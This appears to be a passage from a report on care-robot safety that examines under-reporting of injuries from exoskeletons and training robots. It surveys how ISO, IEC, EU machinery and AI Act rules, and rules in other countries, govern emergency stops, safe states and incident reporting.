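Many injuries may go unrecorded. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found information on adverse effects in only 36 of 87 studies. Five of the 15 articles in *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* did not mention whether any had occurred. In *The effect of the Lokomat® robotic-orthosis system on lower extremity rehabilitation*, a review of a treadmill robot, only one study mentioned an adverse event. When a study doesn't mention injuries, readers can't tell whether none occurred or none were recorded.

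A robot can look worse when researchers record adverse events more thoroughly. Bessler and colleagues found 259 events per 100 people for one training machine, LokoHelp, and 3 per 100 for another, the Gait Trainer. The LokoHelp figure includes headaches, menstrual cramps and dozens of complaints of discomfort, while every event listed for the Gait Trainer was serious enough to interfere with training. Part of the gap is probably due to what the researchers studying each machine chose to count.

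The FDA's database also lacks usage figures. *Investigating the Complications and Causes of Failure of the AngioVac System*, a study of a device for removing blood clots, gives this as the reason why it could not calculate how often failures occur. The same applies to exoskeletons. If N is the number of reported events, q the share of events that people report and S the number of sessions, then

events per session = N/(q × S)

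The 17 exoskeleton reports can't be converted into an event rate without knowing how many sessions were held and what share of events was reported. To illustrate with invented figures, if people held 500,000 sessions and reported every event, there would be one event in about 29,000 sessions. If they held 50,000 sessions and reported only a tenth of the events, there would be one in about 290, a rate 100 times higher. The rise from one report in 2023 to six in 2024 is also hard to interpret, since it could come from more users, more diligent reporting or more dangerous devices.

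Knowing how often robots are used makes it possible to turn an injury count into a rate. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites 1,391 robotic surgery injuries reported to the FDA between 2000 and 2013, a period with more than 1.75 million operations. That is about one reported injury per 1,260 operations, a minimum rate because hospitals may have left some injuries out. Care homes could calculate a similar rate if their robots' software counted every assisted task, and they would need to share only the totals.

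## What do standards and laws require?

The rules for stopping a care robot depend on whether it legally counts as a machine, a medical device or a consumer product. Each class has its own law, standards and duty to report injuries, and a robot can belong to more than one class.

Unlike laws, standards are usually voluntary. In the EU, a maker that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", as the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics* (2024) explains. This means authorities assume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can meet the law another way, but it then has to show that its own solution is safe.

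### One arm, three sets of rules

The class depends largely on the purpose the maker states. The same robot arm could fall under three sets of rules in the EU.

| Stated purpose | Legal class | Main safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels in a closed workshop | Machine | ISO 10218 |
| Fetching and tidying in a home | Machine, and a consumer product if sold to the public | ISO 13482 |
| Feeding people who cannot move their arms | Usually a medical device | IEC 60601-1 |

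EU law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which includes compensating for a disability. Advertisements count as evidence of that purpose, so an advertisement that shows a robot arm feeding a paralysed man contradicts a manual that says the arm is "not a medical device".

The classes overlap. A medical device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements where they are more specific than the medical ones. Machinery law excludes household appliances that electrical or radio equipment law already covers, so the maker of a small home robot must first determine whether its product is a household appliance.

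Buyers of care robots should not rely on an industrial certificate. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots (ISO 10218-1), excludes healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people, service robots and consumer products. A factory-certified arm may have an excellent stop circuit, but the certificate does not cover its use at a bedside.

### ISO 13482 and its three robot types

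The main standard for non-medical care robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers for users of any age or ability, and allows for physical contact. It excludes medical devices, industrial robots, toys, military robots, robots that fly or travel on water, and anything faster than 20 km/h.

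The standard's requirements for control systems include a clause on stopping, along with clauses on speed, force and stability. Other clauses cover power supply, restarting and wrong decisions by the robot. The standard relies on risk assessment. ISO explains that the same hazard can carry a different level of risk on different robots, so the protective measures can differ. If a robot departs from the listed measures, its maker has to assess the risk and determine what protection the robot needs instead.

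This lets a walking frame slow down gently while a mobile helper stops hard. It also allows two makers of similar robots to reach different conclusions about the same danger, and the standard contains few numbers that could resolve the difference. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that there were no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury. It suggested that later editions might include more data on groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women.

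### What the revision changes

ISO has been rewriting the standard to cover service robots in general. BSI's *Robotics*, the proposal for the new edition, says the 2014 edition was written with little experience of robots in real use and paid too little attention to the differences between robot types. It also says some requirements did not reflect what the market for robot parts could supply, and promises "realistic" ones based on manufacturers' experience with certification. That should make the standard easier to apply, but it also carries a risk for residents, because a safe stop may need a part that nobody sells yet, such as a certified balance controller.

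The draft that went to a vote in 2024, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), contains several changes that matter for stopping:

- Wearable robots get a chapter of their own, which opens with the loss of power.
- Braking, starting and restarting have separate subclauses, and another covers moving the robot in an emergency.
- New subclauses deal with wireless controls, with several controls for one robot, and with one control for several robots.
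- Rules on the required reliability of safety functions appear in a binding annex.
- Cybersecurity and data privacy are included for the first time.

The draft also refers makers to ISO 13855, the standard on safety distances. A footnote says they must consider whether the standard's figures suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children", but it doesn't give more suitable figures.

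The draft's most awkward change is that it drops person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. Whether moving a resident from bed to chair counts as transport is debatable. If it does, the service robot standard would have no requirements for the riskiest task of a non-medical robot that carries residents. The robot's maker would have to turn to the hoist standard, ISO 10535, or to the machinery law's rules on lifting.

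In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was still a final draft awaiting approval, and the 2014 edition remained valid. The testing company Intertek already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar announcement, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but this does not establish that ISO has published the standard. Buyers should check ISO's catalogue and ask which edition a certificate refers to.

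Another ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 25874), was a working draft in April 2026. It is to contain the requirements that service and industrial robots share, and may eventually bring the rules for home and factory robots closer together.

### Emergency stops under ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1

ISO 13482 builds on two general standards for machines, including ISO 13850, which sets out how an emergency stop behaves, including the single action that triggers it and the deliberate reset. ISO 13850 also requires at least performance level c, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, or fewer than one in about 38 years of continuous use. Doosan's emergency stop is far more reliable than that. It would be hard to show that a button that works through an ordinary laptop, like the resident's button on the Washington feeding arm, reaches even level c, because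 nobody has established how often the laptop fails.

ISO 13850 calls for a red button on a yellow background, mounted 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor. This height suits a standing worker better than a resident on the floor or in a low bed. Makers of portable buttons must also prevent people from confusing an active button with an inactive one. This confusion is a danger in care settings because a remote with a flat battery looks the same as a working one.

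IEC 60204-1 normally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, both of which end with the motors off. It allows an exception where removing the power would create additional risks, as it could when a robot is holding a person. The robot may then make a controlled stop and keep its motors powered, provided that it monitors whether it stays still. If it fails to stay still, the power has to go off without creating a new danger.

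A lifting robot with good brakes could use this exception, because the brakes would take over when the power went off. A humanoid that balances on two legs could not easily meet the last condition. ISO's separate project on such robots excludes homes.

### Medical robots have to release the patient

The general standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-1, comes closest to what a resident needs. It requires a way to release the patient quickly and safely if the equipment breaks down, the power fails or someone uses the emergency stop.

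The standard also limits when a maker may rely on an emergency stop. The operator must be close enough, and able to react fast enough, to prevent the harm. The stop must not create a new mechanical hazard or interfere with the movement needed to remove the original one. If a robot's arm is pressing on a patient's chest, a stop that keeps the arm from backing away would fail this requirement.

IEC 80601-2-78 adds requirements for rehabilitation robots, such as exoskeletons for stroke patients, which physically help people with impaired movement to train or to compensate for the impairment. It excludes personal care robots, just as ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, so the two standards are meant to leave no gap and not overlap. If a resident wears one exoskeleton for therapy and another for walking to lunch, the two could be subject to different rules for what happens when she falls.

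Makers of non-medical dressing or lifting robots can adopt the release requirement voluntarily. It is easy to test, and a resident caught in a sleeve needs to be released just as much as a patient in a hospital device does.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the EU's older machinery directive on 20 January 2027, keeps nearly the same requirements for emergency stops. The device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must stop the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger certain protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. EU law therefore allows an emergency stop to start an abort procedure, such as withdrawing a fork or lowering a sling.

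Handheld and hand-guided portable machines are exempt from the emergency stop requirement. So are machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures needed to deal with the danger. A humanoid's maker might try to claim this second exemption by arguing that a stop would make the robot fall. That argument is weak if the robot can halt without losing its balance, which the Siemens trials showed is possible, because halting still reduces the risk to someone in its path.

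Other parts of the regulation deal more directly with power loss. No moving part of a machine, and nothing the machine is holding, may fall when the power supply fails. Lifting machines, including those that lift people, must not let the load sink dangerously or drop when the power fails or the operator stops working the controls. An arm that collapses onto the table when it loses power is hard to reconcile with these rules, even if its manual tells users to support the wrist before cutting the power.

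The regulation also has new rules for machines that drive themselves. A remote supervisor may only start or stop such a machine, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through cameras. A care home's remote supervisor therefore may not restart a robot in a room where the camera is covered.

### Safety functions that learn

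The regulation's strictest rules for machine learning apply where safety depends on it. If a safety function has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the maker must involve an independent body in certifying it. This applies to both separate safety components and systems built into a machine.

If separate, conventional circuits limit the force and carry out the stop, this rule does not cover a learned policy that only moves the fork. It probably does cover a neural network that decides when to make a protective stop, which gives makers a reason to keep the safety channel simple. It is less clear whether a network that was trained before the sale and never changes afterwards counts as "self-evolving". Makers should settle this with the independent body early, because the answer decides who has to approve the robot.

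Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The maker must enable the robot to record how its safety software reached its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of changes to the safety software must be available for five years. Winfield and Jirotka's proposed ethical black box would keep similar records, but the regulation's records are for proving to authorities that the machine complies, and these provisions give residents' families no general right to them.

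Two other requirements are especially relevant to care. Where relevant, such machines should respond appropriately to people's words, gestures and facial expressions, and explain what they are about to do. Designers also have to consider the psychological stress that working close to a machine can cause. A robot that stops abruptly beside a frightened resident could fail to meet both requirements, although neither sets a measurable limit.

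### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text as amended up to July 2026). The button or procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

That wording suits care better than a demand to cut the power, but the article does not define a safe state. The term is better read as including the resident, because oversight under the article is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. A maker who considered only the robot could treat motors off and brakes on as a safe state, even with the resident hanging in the sling. Makers should write down the safe state of both the robot and the person for each task.

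Besides a stop button, the article requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results. The oversight measures must match the risk, the robot's autonomy and the setting. The maker can build them into the robot, specify measures for the care home to take, or do both.

Part of this structure does not apply in a private home. The Act calls the organisation that uses a system the deployer. The definition, as quoted on the *Article 14* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the law, excludes personal, non-professional use. Unlike a care home, a daughter who buys a robot for her father is therefore not a deployer, and nobody has a legal duty to train her or assign her as overseer. So the stop on a home robot has to work for someone who has read only the button's label.

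### Which care robots are high-risk?

The AI Act can class a system as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is in a product covered by the laws in Annex I. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 14 applies to the first group from 2 December 2027 and to the second from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both from earlier dates.

Most care robots could only be high-risk through the product route, which has two conditions. The AI has to be a safety component of a regulated product or be such a product itself, and the product has to need an independent assessment. This has some surprising results:

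- A rehabilitation exoskeleton usually needs an independent assessment as a medical device, so AI that controls it would be high-risk.
- EU guidance puts patient hoists in the lowest medical class, which normally needs no such assessment. A learned policy on a hoist of that class could avoid the label although it holds a person in the air.
- A feeding arm in the lowest class would avoid it for the same reason.
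- A robot sold as a machine would come under this route if its safety functions learn, because those need an independent assessment.

Annex III of the EU AI Act mostly lists uses such as recruitment and policing, but it also includes emotion recognition. A robot that infers fear from a resident's face or pulse could be high-risk for that reason alone. The Act's recitals do not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a robot that looks only for pain would not be high-risk on this ground. The distinction is hard to maintain in dementia care, where agitation may be the only visible sign of pain. The Act would forbid using the same camera to read carers' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

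How the AI Act applies to a robot covered by the Machinery Regulation depends on which section of the Act's Annex I lists the machinery law. For products under Section A, the Act's requirements apply directly, and the maker can show in a single assessment that the robot meets both laws. For products under Section B, Article 14 does not apply directly, and the EU has to write the article's requirements into the product law instead. The original Act put machinery in Section A, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, so makers should check the consolidated annex before planning an assessment.

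The Machinery Regulation applies about 18 months before the AI Act's rules for regulated products, which apply from August 2028. Until then, the binding EU rules for stopping most AI-controlled care robots are those for machines and medical devices.

### Who has to report an injury?

After an injury, the deadlines run from the moment the responsible party learns of it.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
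|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device law | Maker | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, among other things | 15 days; 10 for a death |
| EU consumer product law | Maker | Accidents that caused death or serious effects on health | Without undue delay |
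| US medical device rules | Maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days in urgent cases |
| US medical device rules | Nursing home or hospital | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |

Suppose a hook on a robotic hoist begins to open, and a carer presses the stop button before the resident falls. Under EU medical device law, the maker may have to report this because the fault "might have led" to a serious injury. Under the AI Act, it would not normally count as a serious incident because nobody was harmed. The medical device rule is more useful for learning, but it works only if the carer tells the maker. A carer who fixes the hook and finishes the transfer may not think there is anything to report.

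The AI Act avoids most double reporting. If the AI is part of a medical device, the provider reports injuries under device law and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. If a care home used a robot to restrain a resident unlawfully, that might be such a breach.

### The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and China

Other countries also divide care robots by purpose, though with different main instruments.

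| Country | Main instrument for care robots | Notable for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA device classes; UL 3300 for non-medical service robots | Exoskeleton makers have to test manual override controls |
| United Kingdom | General laws on machines, medical devices and equipment at work | Equipment that lifts people needs a thorough examination every six months |
| Japan | JIS B 8445, the national version of ISO 13482 | Public support for listed types of care robot |
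| China | GB/T 36530, the national version of ISO 13482 | Voluntary; medical robots need separate approval |

In the United States, the FDA puts powered leg exoskeletons in its middle risk class, with special controls. Makers must show through testing that the commands and safeguards still work under worst-case conditions and after long use, and they must verify any manual override. Simple aids for eating or dressing are in the lowest class. Home robots without a medical purpose come under consumer safety law. Intertek calls UL 3300 the North American counterpart of ISO 13482. UL 3300 is voluntary, but retailers and insurers may insist on it.

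Britain has no law specifically for care robots, but workplace rules require care homes to provide suitable equipment, with emergency stop controls where appropriate, and to have lifting equipment examined regularly. An examiner who knows hoists may have little experience with AI control software. If someone buys a robot for a parent and employs no carer, these rules don't require anyone to examine it.

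Japan played a large part in writing ISO 13482. Its ministries also publish a list of priority areas for care technology, including lifting, walking and bathing. Public funding follows the list, so officials can steer makers towards safe designs without a separate law on care robots. China labels recommended national standards "GB/T" and mandatory ones "GB". Chinese ministries began a pilot programme for elderly care robots in 2025, which could provide evidence from real homes if the organisers publish faults as well as successes.

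### Are the standards too loose?

Jae-Seong Lee, a policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revised ISO 13482 leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), he argues that safety depends on both the robot and the person, because the robot changes what the person does, which in turn affects what the robot perceives and does next. He says the standard acknowledges the hazards this creates but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them.

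A stop can start a loop in which the robot and the resident react to each other. For example, if a walking robot brakes sharply, the resident might grab its arm to steady herself. The robot could then register the pull as a collision and back away, making her fall. The braking and the retreat could each pass a test on their own, but only a test with a moving, frightened person, or a good imitation of one, would reveal the danger.

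ISO (2020) published a technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, with safety tests for the robots covered by ISO 13482, so part of the criticism would be wrong if read to mean that no test methods exist. But makers decide which tests to run and with what settings, and ISO adds that a maker's risk assessment can justify tests that are not in the report. Lee is therefore still right on the narrower point that a maker can follow the guidance without testing how a frail person reacts to a stop.

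Standards bodies have no power to punish anyone, so Lee's complaint about enforcement is better addressed to lawmakers, who decide which standards count as proof of safety. In the EU, national authorities can order a dangerous machine off the market, whatever standard its maker followed.

He also asks whose body and behaviour the standard treats as normal. He argues that older adults are often the main intended users, yet the working groups do not systematically include them. The committee's structure makes this likely. ISO lists 33 national standards bodies as participating members of its robotics committee, and these bodies send experts. Few care home residents have the time, money or health to join international meetings. Standards bodies could instead visit residents and show them prototypes of a stop button before setting its height, its size or the force needed to press it.

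Other researchers have found gaps in the standards. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, examined how the 2014 edition applies to robots that move among passers-by and called for a new standard. A care home corridor with visitors is a similar setting. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that work on adapting the key standards lags behind the technology. Most studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards, cybersecurity or social questions.

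In July 2025, Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers published *Automating the Home*, a report calling for rules written for care robots in private homes. According to Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, the report finds no clear British framework for such robots. It argues that the strict standards for factories and hospitals do not fit homes with children, pets and untrained users. Its nine recommendations include home safety standards based on ISO 13482 but backed by national law, regular testing, a national system for monitoring safety problems, and a dedicated regulator.

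In *Robots are nearly ready to provide home care*, Flaig writes that the report's author, Helen Meese, told a press briefing that existing rules need adapting to the risks of the home, such as privacy, cybersecurity and the way people and robots interact. The report concentrates on socially assistive robots, such as the talking companion ElliQ, which rarely bear a person's weight. Rules built around them would need a separate part on lifting, feeding and dressing, where a bad stop does the most harm. A dedicated regulator would need engineers, doctors and care specialists. The existing regulators for medical devices and product safety already employ some of these experts, so giving one of those regulators clear responsibility might be faster.

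The strongest argument for flexible, risk-based standards is that the right way to stop a robot depends on its task. A single rule for all care robots, such as cutting the power within half a second, would injure some of the people it was meant to protect. Fixed rules also become outdated. Nobody setting a limit in 2014 could have anticipated robots that run on vision-language-action models, but a duty to assess the risk applies to them without change.

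This flexibility has drawbacks. The maker assesses its own product, has money at stake, and usually knows more about engineering than about frail people. Buyers also cannot easily compare two assessments. Standards could reduce these problems by specifying the result and leaving the method open. For a lifting robot, the standard could require the maker to show that one carer can get a dummy of a given weight onto a bed within two minutes, after an emergency stop, after a power failure and after a computer crash. The maker could still choose brakes, a reserve battery or a hand crank. Two minutes is only an example, but residents and carers could help choose the figure, and any buyer could understand the result.
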